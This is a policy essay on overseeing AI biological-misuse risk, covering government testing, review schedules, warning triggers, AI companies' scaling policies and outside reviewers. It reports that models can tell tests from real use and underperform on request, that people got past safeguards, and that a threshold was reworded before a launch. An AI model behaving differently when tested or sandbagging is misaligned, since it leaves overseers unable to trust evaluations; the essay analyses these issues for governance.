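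The testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they examined, but the better safeguards were improving. For some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as to get past those of a model released six months earlier.

Some of these results are alarming, but no official was required to act on them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the findings will inform policy and guide work with developers, but it names no decision that must follow and no date for the next edition. The institute's testing has practical value because its private findings lead to repairs when a company is willing, as OpenAI was in 2025, but an unwilling company could read the same findings and change nothing.

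By November 2026 the AI Security Institute had listed no second edition among its publications, although the first covered models released only up to October 2025. Nobody had promised a date for the second. The institute publishes single studies much more often, including two on biological tools in October 2026. In one, its researchers found that leaving dangerous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard for published protein models, but that further training might undo it. In the other, they tested whether AI agents that write software can rebuild a biological tool from limited published information. If agents can do this, restricting access to such tools achieves little.

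### A review that Britain did not visibly adopt

In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience asked for a regular review of biological tools. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues proposed that UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, assess the whole range of these tools, with its parent department DSIT leading the work. They thought testing each tool was not yet practical, so the assessors would instead read the scientific literature and consult experts, repeating the exercise regularly. The results would help officials decide which standards should apply to which tools, and which protections needed research.

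The government does not appear to have adopted this. The trends report focuses on general-purpose models, and UK AISI's publications up to November 2026 include no recurring review of biological tools, though officials may conduct one privately. The nearest public equivalent is the centre's 2025 survey with RAND Europe. Outside groups can count and rate tools, but DSIT has no duty to respond to their findings.

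Smith and colleagues reasonably started with a review rather than regulation, because nobody understood the risks well enough to draft a sensible law. But their published summary gives the frequency only as "regularly" and does not define when understanding would be good enough for ministers to decide.

### American plans

In their 2025 report, the National Academies recommended that the Defense Department and CAISI's predecessor develop an "if-then" strategy, under which officials would monitor new data sets as well as models. Biological data are slow and expensive to collect, and a model can't learn a skill without suitable data, so a new data set can give warning before the capability exists. For example, if researchers assembled good data linking viruses' genomes to the way outbreaks spread, officials would start checking for models that could predict how easily a virus transmits.

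This gives earlier notice than testing finished models. But in the committee's examples, the triggered action is to evaluate, monitor or assess something else. The committee also wanted thresholds to trigger protective measures, and it left the agencies to work out what those should be.

Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* in July 2023, and House members introduced a matching bill. The Act would have required the health department's preparedness office, led by the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, to assess whether people could use AI to develop new pathogens or weapons. The office would also have had to respond with "strategic initiatives or activities", which the bill did not define. Regular monitoring and a summary in the National Health Security Strategy were optional. AGORA, a database of AI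 laws and bills, reproduces the text and lists the bill as defunct.

The same senators had paired it with a second bill that would have the health department write a strategy for AI threats, as MeriTalk's *Senators want assessment of AI created biosecurity threats* reported. They reintroduced the second bill in February 2025, giving the department 180 days to write the strategy. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats*.

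A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 comes closer to including the missing part. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would require an assessment of federal biosecurity powers and a plan for filling the gaps, which the executive branch would then have to begin carrying out within existing law. The assessment covers the government's powers rather than what AI can do, but the same approach would work for an assessment of AI capabilities.

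In July 2026, the White House science office promised a monitoring group as part of its new policy on risky research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* quotes the commitment to convene officials from several agencies to monitor advances where biology and AI meet, including purely computational research. The policy mostly does not regulate purely computational research, so the group may be the only body with a reason to follow it closely. The article does not list the group's members, its schedule or any action that a finding would trigger.

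| Assessment | Who assesses | Evidence | How often | Who receives it | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK trends report | UK AISI | Tests of general-purpose models | One edition so far | Public, government, companies | Nothing specified |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposal | UK AISI, led by DSIT | Scientific literature and experts | "Regularly" | Government | Nothing specified |
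| 2023 US bill (defunct) | Health department's preparedness office | Left to the office | Regular monitoring optional | Summary in a national strategy, optional | Undefined "initiatives or activities" |
| July 2026 US group | Several agencies | Advances in AI and biology | No published schedule | No published recipient | Nothing published |
| National Academies advice | Defense Department and CAISI | Data sets and model capabilities | Continuously | Left to the agencies | Assess further; protective measures left open |

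The last column is nearly empty, and governments may prefer not to commit in advance to acting on a finding. Without such a commitment, officials can weigh the finding against everything else at the time. This is useful when the evidence is odd or the proposed action would be foolish, but it also lets officials leave awkward decisions to their successors.

### How far capability moves between reviews

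An assessment describes the models that existed at the time. A capability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* months. If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold, or 2^(12/4), between yearly reviews.

Publication takes time too. Suppose assessors collect evidence every January and publish it in April. Just before the next edition appears the following April, the newest published evidence is 15 months old. This maximum age is the interval between assessments plus the publication delay, so shortening either by three months reduces it equally.

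| Review | Oldest the evidence gets | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter, published at once | 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Every quarter, published three months late | 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Every year, published at once | 12 months | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Every year, published three months late | 15 months | 13-fold | 3.7-fold |

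The four-month figure comes from software. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by the time a human expert would need. It found that this length had doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Biological ability need not follow this pace. A model may improve quickly at answering questions but slowly at helping someone who lacks manual skill in the laboratory, and cells still take the same time to grow. A software task that is eight times as long is also not eight times as dangerous. The calculation shows how quickly a review could go out of date if AI's biological ability improved as fast as its software ability. Officials who choose a yearly interval should have some reason to think it improves more slowly.

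The estimate behind the eight-month column has since been revised. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months, and the trends report used the same figure in December. By February 2026, the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the next leading models beat that trend too. An official who read the report in December and chose yearly reviews would have expected task length to grow a little under threefold before the next review. At the February rate, it would grow nearly sixfold.

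The trends report estimates that published models are four to eight months behind the best commercial ones, which is another reason to prefer shorter gaps between assessments. A yearly review could first identify a dangerous capability after somebody had already published a model with the same capability, and no company could withdraw that model. The estimate covers AI in general, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

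Laboratory trials take too long to repeat every three months, so a quarterly review would have to rely on quick tests and add results from slower studies as they finish.

### Panjabi's warning signs

A trigger speeds up the response by tying it to an event. Raj Panjabi, a doctor and formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, recalls an example from 2023. H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. If the virus was spreading between people, the government would need to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

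Panjabi advised waiting. He and his colleagues had already agreed to treat sustained person-to-person transmission as the sign of a pandemic. Officials compared records from emergency rooms near the village with those from earlier years and found no unexpected rise. Agreeing on the sign in advance kept them from overreacting, and it would have made a real emergency hard to explain away.

Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that nobody has done the same for AI and biology. When the article was published on 9 October, companies had just signed a voluntary White House accord that left them largely responsible for judging when a risk was serious enough to act on. Panjabi proposes three signs, each with an action. The last column adds a question that his article leaves open.

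| Warning sign | Action it should set off | Still to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to get past experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators try to defeat models' safeguards before release, instead of relying on companies' voluntary disclosures | Who confirms the case, and whether one is enough |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design software add watermarks and tracing tools | How a supplier would know that AI had generated the sequence |
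| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop machines | How large a reduction is "substantial" |

Panjabi's signs all concern people moving from written plans to laboratory work. He deliberately leaves out the event that gets the most attention, a chatbot answering a dangerous question, because someone with a written plan still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory to make a pathogen. This focus is sensible, given how differently novices performed in written exercises and in the laboratory.

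The actions fit the signs less well. A supplier can reliably recognise an AI-generated sequence only if tracing tools already exist, so the second action has to come before the second sign. Independent testing before release is likewise one of the better ways to discover that a model helps beginners. Congress also can't set up a screening system in the week after an alarm. These actions are standing precautions, and people already wanted them. Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* reports that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, on which Panjabi serves, had called earlier in 2026 for investment in testing models and in DNA screening that adapts to AI.

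It would be better to build the precautions now and attach quicker actions to the signs. For example, if a supplier received a suspicious AI-generated order, other suppliers could hold similar orders for a person to check, and CAISI could retest the model within ten days. Someone would also need to be responsible for each action. In 2023 Panjabi knew who would brief the president and what the government would buy, but he names nobody to act on his three signs for AI.

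*Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop in Paris where about 25 experts from government, industry and research supported the general idea of "if-then" rules based on measurable signs. They thought such rules could prompt timely action even when nobody can calculate the full risk. No government has yet run such a system for AI and biology long enough to learn how it fails.

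### False alarms and missed ones

Most alarms about a rare danger will be false, even if the test is quite good. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 new models cross a dangerous threshold, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The test will raise 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only about a third will be real. If every alarm delayed a launch by three months, companies would soon have a strong case for abolishing the test.

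A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. A second test that was equally accurate would cut the 140 alarms to about 50, about 40 of them real. But requiring both tests to raise an alarm would miss about 10 of the 50 dangerous models, whereas the first alone missed 5. Officials can keep most of the benefit by matching the action to the evidence. The first alarm would oblige the company only to pay for another test and delay the launch for a week or two, and the second would trigger the expensive measures.

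A trigger can also fail by letting a dangerous model pass. The International AI Safety Report (2026), which more than 100 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. In 2025, UK AISI found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform on tests when its researchers told them to, though it had not seen any do so unprompted. A trigger may also miss a danger because no one tested the model, users later combined it with a better biological tool, or nobody pieced together the separate signs.

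One could respond by requiring less evidence before acting. RAND takes this approach in its August 2026 design, warning that "waiting until more-advanced biological threats are undeniable will be waiting too long", as quoted by Homeland Security Newswire. The argument is persuasive for actions that impose little burden and can be reversed. It is weaker for actions that would keep a useful model from thousands of biologists for months, because their lost work is also a harm, possibly a large one if the work was on vaccines.

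### Disputes and moved goalposts

Even with a good test, people will disagree about whether the result meets the trigger. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the Bengio report on an "evaluation gap", meaning that test scores alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. A company can therefore cite the gap to argue that a high score overstates its model's risk, and a critic can cite it to argue that a low score understates the risk.

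Whether an assessment triggers action depends largely on whether the rules require proof of danger or proof of safety. Panjabi's third sign requires proof that AI has reduced the need for experience. By contrast, several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would help novices make a biological weapon, according to the International AI Safety Report. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to settle whether AI helped, so it would trigger action only if officials act whenever they can't rule out the danger.

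The two standards also encourage different behaviour. If officials act only on proof, a company does best by running small trials that prove nothing. If they act unless someone can rule out the danger, the company has a reason to pay for a larger trial that might clear its model. The second standard would cause more false alarms at first, but it puts the burden of uncertainty on the party best able to reduce it. It seems better for the largest companies, but a university group that publishes a small biological tool could not afford such a trial, so officials would have to test the tool themselves or accept weaker evidence.

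Once a result meets a trigger, those burdened by the response have a reason to argue that the trigger was set in the wrong place, and sometimes they will be right. Help Net Security reports that leading models now succeed on nearly all of the longest tasks in UK AISI's cyber suite, so a trigger based on that suite would no longer distinguish between new models. Biologists could similarly learn that a test everyone relied on was only weakly related to success in the laboratory. Triggers therefore have to be open to revision to remain useful, but a trigger serves no purpose if its owner can change it on the day it is met.

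A reasonable compromise is to let changes take effect only after the next scheduled review and to require the agreed action until then. A body other than the one burdened by the action should approve the new wording and publish it beside the old. When a test becomes too easy, officials can run its replacement alongside it for a few months so that nobody can use the switch to hide an unwelcome result.

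### Fixed dates, triggers or both

Fixed review dates suit institutions because a department can hire staff and reserve money in advance, and Parliament or Congress can see when a review fails to appear. Britain's yearly progress reports on biological security have this advantage. Scheduled reviews also catch slow changes that no one thought to name as a trigger. They give officials an occasion to remove safeguards that are no longer useful, which triggers rarely cover.

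The drawback of scheduled reviews is that their timing is unrelated to events. A model released the week after a yearly review can be on sale for nearly 12 months before the next one, and a company that knows the timetable could plan its release for that week. A review that always ends in "no change" also tends to become a routine that junior staff complete by reusing last year's text.

Triggers prompt action faster than repeated assessments, and they let people debate the response in advance, when things are calmer and nobody knows which company will suffer. But they cover only dangers that someone foresaw. They also need continuous monitoring, which is expensive. CAISI, with its small budget, would struggle to follow every new model, data set and biological tool. A trigger may also go unnoticed for years if the person responsible for watching for it has left.

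Scheduled reviews and triggers mostly fail in different circumstances, so using both is worth the extra administration. A workable system would have a short quarterly check using quick tests, a full annual review that includes laboratory evidence, and a few triggers for action between reviews. The annual review would also examine the triggers, including whether anyone is still watching for them. Three or four well-chosen triggers would probably work better than thirty, because officials need to be able to remember them at any hour.

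The mixture still needs a rule for what happens if the responsible official does nothing. The simplest rule is that the stricter safeguard takes effect automatically unless that official signs a public decision to waive it. Some industries would find this intolerable, and their objection would be reasonable for a risk with frequent false alarms. This is another reason to keep the automatic measure short and easy to reverse.

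### The test case with a date and a trigger

Suppose the company finds its dangerous result in March, a few weeks before launch. If assessors report only each December, the finding would wait nine months for the next report. Panjabi's first sign, as he worded it, would not prompt action yet either, because the company has only test results and nobody has actually used the model to get past an experimental problem. To cover this case, the trigger would have to include a credible test result.

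With that change, the company would tell CAISI within two days, and CAISI would have ten days to repeat the most important tests. Until CAISI finished, the company could release the model to vetted users but not to the public. If CAISI confirmed the finding, or could not rule it out, the company would launch with stricter biological filters, and DNA suppliers and the health department would get a short warning without the details. The company would bear the cost of the delay and a laboratory trial, which would start at once. The government would pay for its own tests and any extra disease monitoring. In the United States in late 2026, all of this would happen only if the company had agreed to it beforehand.

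CAISI would reassess the risk after three months, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The company could relax its filters and restore biologists' access if the trial by then suggested that novices gained little, but would keep the filters if it suggested a large gain. By the following winter, though, someone might have published a model with the same ability. Strict filters on the company's product would then inconvenience its customers and stop few attackers, and officials would do better to put their effort into DNA screening and hospital laboratories.

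## Decisions inside AI companies and outside checks on them

That timetable works only if the company tells officials what it has found. Before anyone outside hears of a dangerous result, the company's staff have chosen the tests, interpreted the scores and advised someone senior on whether to launch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for these decisions. Under all three policies, the company tests a model, compares the results with capability thresholds and strengthens the model's safeguards if it reaches one. The policies are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own.

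### From a test score to a launch

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that automatically marked questions with fixed answers made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These questions are easy to repeat and make it easy to compare companies. But thresholds concern what a person could do with a model, so somebody still has to judge that from the scores.

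Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. Other specialists have to judge whether a model could replace such a person, and few people are qualified to do so.

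Anthropic's experts assess these risks in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of its directors. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already create.

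OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the chief executive or a delegate can reject. A board committee can delay a release. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, staff write a safety case when a model reaches a threshold, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release.

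| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, though it usually learns of the decision afterwards |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board and its safety committee |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety staff | Internal governance bodies | Google's senior management |

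If the company in the test case followed Anthropic's procedure, its directors could learn of the dangerous result after the chief executive had approved the launch. They could still object or dismiss the chief executive, but withdrawing a product that customers have started to use is harder than refusing to approve it.

The same two executives also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. The officer settles questions about what the policy means. Anthropic has some protections against the two executives misusing these powers. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, staff can report violations anonymously to someone other than the officer, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns. These protections depend on an employee noticing a problem and being willing to raise it even if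 doing so displeases the chief executive.

### What the thresholds have changed

The lower biological thresholds have already led companies to add safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as having "High" capability in biology and added safeguards to match. It had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and described the rating as a precaution. Anthropic had made a similar choice two months earlier with Claude Opus 4, explaining that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons.

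In September 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1 but not CB-2. The company promises to keep protections for CB-1 models at least as strong as those it introduced for Opus 4, including classifiers, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. If a model reached CB-2, Anthropic would extend equally strong protections to more kinds of use and give policymakers recommendations for detecting the most worrying threats early.

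Anthropic recommends considerably more than this for the whole industry. It thinks any developer whose model reaches CB-2 should be able to make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the model would make even well-funded attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security that could withstand much more capable thieves. Anthropic hasn't promised to meet this standard unilaterally, so it could build a model that reaches CB-2, do everything in its own plan, and still fall short of what it believes safety requires.

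The company also changed the definition of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company acknowledges in its August Risk Report that its models may give such attackers significant uplift, but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold. That conclusion could have been much harder to defend under the old wording.

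Anthropic says the new definition better tracks the threat it is worried about. This has some merit, because "significantly help" could describe a good textbook. But the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that considering only whether a model can substitute for experts leaves out other ways it could be dangerous. He also expects any leading company to rewrite a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has technically crossed. He thinks companies should accept the downsides of honouring the original wording even when they believe it is mistaken, because "that is what commitments are for".

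His criticism of the timing is persuasive. If the new wording had applied only to later models, nobody would have had to wonder whether the company changed the test to pass it. The timing doesn't show that this was the motive.

### The pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company had to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level if it could not introduce the required protections immediately. The rewritten policy dropped the promise to meet a fixed safety standard regardless of what rivals do.

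The company's reason is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If the most careful company stops while others continue, the others set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. In the policy, the company acknowledges that this has not happened yet but says it is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic retained two promises to delay, both of which depend on its competitors. If it had a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that nobody else would soon have one, it would delay until it either had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained or lost its lead. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had adequate protections and its own were weaker. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

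Neither promise covers biology directly. "Highly capable" refers to a threshold for automating AI research, roughly the point at which AI could replace the company's researchers or double the pace of progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls this a very high bar. A model could help a team design a new pathogen while still being far below that threshold, and then no promise to delay would apply.

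The argument about competitors is also weaker for biological misuse than for a general race in AI. Suppose five companies sell models with the same dangerous ability, and one of them has poor filters. Someone who wants to cause an outbreak can use that one, so a pause by any of the other four would achieve little. But if only one company has such a model, its pause keeps the ability from everyone until a rival catches up. Health agencies and DNA suppliers could use that time to prepare. As far as it knows, the company in the test case is the only one with such a model.

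Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead follows the same logic, so extending that promise to CB-2 would be consistent. The company might reply that it can rarely be sure how far along its competitors are, and that a delay would keep a better model from vaccine researchers. But the delay could be short, and vetted scientists could still have access during it.

Defenders of the new policy can point out that Anthropic now discloses more. GovAI notes that the Risk Reports allow the company to announce that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high even while it goes ahead. Such an announcement is useful to a government that is ready to act on it, but to the public it may look like the company is warning about a danger it is helping to create.

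### Who gets access without the filters

Companies can make strict filters less of a burden by exempting people they trust. In October 2024, Anthropic proposed judging applicants for trusted access by how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their use would be. These checks were meant to compensate for the safeguards that approved users would no longer face. Anthropic's current policy still allows exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users.

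An established university can satisfy both criteria fairly easily. It has a known address, a biosafety committee and published work, and it can describe a project that clearly benefits patients. A small company or an independent scientist may do equally good work but have less evidence to offer. Applicants must also explain unpublished research to a company that may work with their competitors. Less established applicants may well wait longer than the mpox researchers did for AlphaFold3.

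As filters grow stricter, more scientists need exemptions. If a company tightens its filters without hiring more people to review applications, scientists wait longer for exemptions, which restricts their work further. The company could limit the damage by publishing how long decisions take, giving reasons for refusals, and letting someone outside the product team hear appeals.

Vetting cannot reveal what someone will do later. Checking credentials would probably not have kept out the scientists who got around Anthropic's safeguards. The company banned them only after it detected and investigated their activity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Trusted users still need monitoring, and they should perhaps get only the exemptions their projects require. For example, someone who studies how plants resist disease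 does not need unrestricted help with human viruses.

Anthropic has also mistakenly given many people unfiltered access to its models. It pays contractors to converse with the models and rate the answers, and uses the results to improve the models. The Next Web reports that the biological filters did not run on the platforms these contractors used from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious conversations, so the usual monitoring had no records to check.

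Outside firms had vetted these contractors, and many of the firms had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers described by CB-1. Anthropic later had one of its models search every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the tests. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clear misuse.

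This is reassuring, although staff read only conversations that the model had flagged, and the model could have missed a subtle case. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of the same kind had become more likely. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", because the February report had not considered these platforms. The company deserves credit for publishing this. However, its filters were off for tens of thousands of people when it made the earlier assessment, and no procedure for approving the report had revealed the problem.

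### What outside reviewers can see

An outside reviewer who saw only the February report would have had the same blind spot. A reviewer's usefulness therefore depends first on access. It also depends on whether anyone has to respond to their findings.

SecureBio has reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons. The public can read only a redacted version, and the omitted details matter in biology because an outsider who sees only a summary of a test can't tell whether the questions were hard or the experts well chosen. SecureBio can judge both because it created the Virology Capabilities Test and employs virologists as well as software engineers.

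SecureBio also has close ties to the industry. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that the organisation licenses its evaluations to several leading AI companies and receives grants from the Frontier Model Forum, which those companies fund. SecureBio has supplied training data and lists of dangerous topics used to design several models' safeguards. It may therefore review safeguards it helped build.

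Anthropic's rules exclude reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. SecureBio probably passes the second test, because it also has a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and government work in the United States and Europe. But the word "entirely" makes that test easy to pass. A reviewer who earned half its income from AI companies could still qualify, despite having a strong reason to stay on good terms with them.

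METR (2026) reviewed another part of the February report, Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. After receiving non-public material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. Anthropic allowed the criticism to be published, though nothing in the policy required the company to change its decision. The review did not cover biology, but it is a useful precedent because it shows that an outsider with confidential access can disagree in public.

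The timing of these reviews also limits their influence. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive approves a report before outside reviewers receive it. The company sends it to them within a week of sending it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days. The reviewers could therefore finish five weeks after the decision they are reviewing, although the company hopes eventually to have their comments before the board considers a report.

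Anthropic must commission a review only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information, so a biological finding doesn't require one. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review of any report, but The Next Web found that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. thezvi argues that it should do so next time. A simple improvement would be to require a review whenever a model reaches or nears a biological threshold.

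Anthropic also had its own model, Mythos 5, review a draft of the August report. It gave the model access to internal documents, staff messages and code, and instructed it to look for omissions. The review took 24 minutes and criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record justified. No human outsider could read so much so quickly. Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own product, however, so its review can help people decide where to look but cannot replace an independent judgement.

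Embedded evaluators might combine such access with more independence. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators present during a model's development could ask which services the filters cover and check the records for each. They might have found the gap in the contractor platforms, which a reader of the finished report would have missed.

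However, evaluators who work beside the staff every day may come to share their assumptions. They also depend on the company for access. The company can later narrow a promise made in a speech or an essay. The commitments would be worth more if the evaluators had a separate employer, a fixed term and permission to take a concern to CAISI without asking the company. For biology, at least one of them would need laboratory experience with pathogens.

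The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump, added another type of reviewer, an outside auditor. It also covers internal controls and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor normally checks a company against a standard, and the industry has no common threshold for biological risk. Two auditors could therefore approve opposite decisions about equally dangerous models if each company had followed its own rules. The signatories could make the audits more useful by agreeing on a few biological tests and publishing their auditors' names, what the auditors saw and which objections remain unresolved.

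State law can give outside review more force than a voluntary accord can. Illinois and California both have laws that bear on audits of AI developers. The best-known Californian law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies largely on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million. A company can get into legal trouble for ignoring a promise it has published, but it may respond by promising less.

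How much an audit law helps biosecurity depends on what the auditor has to judge. About once a year, Anthropic already commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review does not cover whether the results were safe. Such a reviewer could confirm that the right executives approved the February report and that employees had a chance to criticise it, without discovering that the filters were off elsewhere. An audit of the safeguards themselves could have found the problem, though it would cost more and need scarce specialists.

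| Outside check | What it may see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports and regular briefings | An outside review of a report; its approval is necessary if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks |
| SecureBio and METR as reviewers | Confidential material behind parts of a Risk Report | Nothing, but they can disagree publicly |
| Annual reviewer of Anthropic's procedures | Evidence of whether staff followed the policy | Nothing |
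| Embedded evaluators | Work in progress, on terms agreed with the company | Nothing by law |
| Auditors under the Accord | What the company agrees to show them | Nothing by law |
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and reports | Disclosure, with financial penalties |

None of these reviewers can make a company postpone a launch because of a biological test result. The Trust comes closest, but only when the company relies on its rivals' risks. A reviewer who could make the company wait ten days for CAISI's retest would affect the company's decision more than a second or third reviewer who can only comment.

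### University groups and small developers

Few of these checks would affect a university group that trains a genome model. Such a group might be a professor, two postdoctoral researchers and some students. It has no board committee, and no safety officer whose work an embedded evaluator could check. Laws written for large AI companies generally don't apply to these groups, and Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork.

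The research funder is in the best position to intervene. It can ask about misuse before the work begins, when the group can still leave dangerous data out of the training set or plan to restrict access. It can also pay for a specialist to test the model before publication. A sensible funder would ask most groups for only a page or so about misuse, and reserve expensive tests for models that work with human viruses or similarly sensitive subjects. But these checks wouldn't reach privately funded developers, and a funder in one country has no authority over a group in another.

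Universities could provide a second opinion through the committees that already review laboratory work. Those committees know about pathogens but may have nobody who understands what a model can do, and work done entirely on a computer often falls outside their remit. Several universities could share a specialist, since each would see only a few risky models a year.

Journals and the websites that host models can set conditions for researchers who have no public funding. A journal can require an account of the risks before it accepts a paper, and a hosting site can hold back a model's weights while someone checks them. Both act only after the researchers have done the work and want credit for it, and researchers who meet resistance can publish somewhere else. Cloud providers could act sooner for models that need a lot of computing power, but smaller models can run on a university's own machines.

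Large AI companies can cover part of this gap, since they control agents that operate these tools. Mueller and Donoughe describe a test in which agents used protein-design software effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently across a multi-step design task. Companies can run such tests with the biological tools people are most likely to use, without help from the university that made them. If an agent and a tool prove dangerous together, the company can stop its agent from operating the tool. It can't do the same for an agent that someone runs on a private computer, so the funder's questions at the start of a project would still be necessary.

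## Public health bodies and the exchange of warnings

If someone runs an AI agent and a biological tool on a private computer, no company can watch what they do. The first sign of misuse might be a patient whose infection the hospital can't identify. A public health agency will spot that patient sooner if an AI company or a DNA supplier has already told it what to look for. But the published British and American arrangements for sharing such warnings give health agencies only a small role.

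### What health agencies offer and need

Health agencies understand pathogens better than most AI companies do. A company's filter can flag a question about a virus, but only a specialist can tell whether the experiment behind it would make the virus more dangerous or is a routine step in developing a vaccine.

Public health bodies also run the systems that detect outbreaks. British laboratories have routinely checked sewage for poliovirus since 2014. The UK government reports that the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) has built a system that collects wastewater from 31 sites and has supported tests for 12 priority pathogens. Tests for known pathogens could miss an engineered one, so UKHSA also collects sequencing results from hospitals. In a pilot between October 2025 and March 2026, sequencing found microbes suspected of causing disease in over 90% of about 900 samples. That is encouraging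 for ordinary infections, but it is unclear how quickly staff would recognise an engineered one.

Once an outbreak starts, health agencies lead the response. When hantavirus broke out on the cruise ship MV Hondius in the South Atlantic in April 2026, the UK Health Security Agency coordinated several departments, which sent a mobile laboratory to Saint Helena, traced contacts and parachuted medical help onto the island of Tristan da Cunha. Health agencies also help develop tests, vaccines and treatments. A new British testing laboratory should be able to process 13,000 samples in eight hours once fully running.

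In return, health agencies need early warning. With even a week's notice, UKHSA could check whether existing tests would detect a suspected pathogen, ask hospitals to send in unusual samples and find out how much of the relevant medicine the country has.

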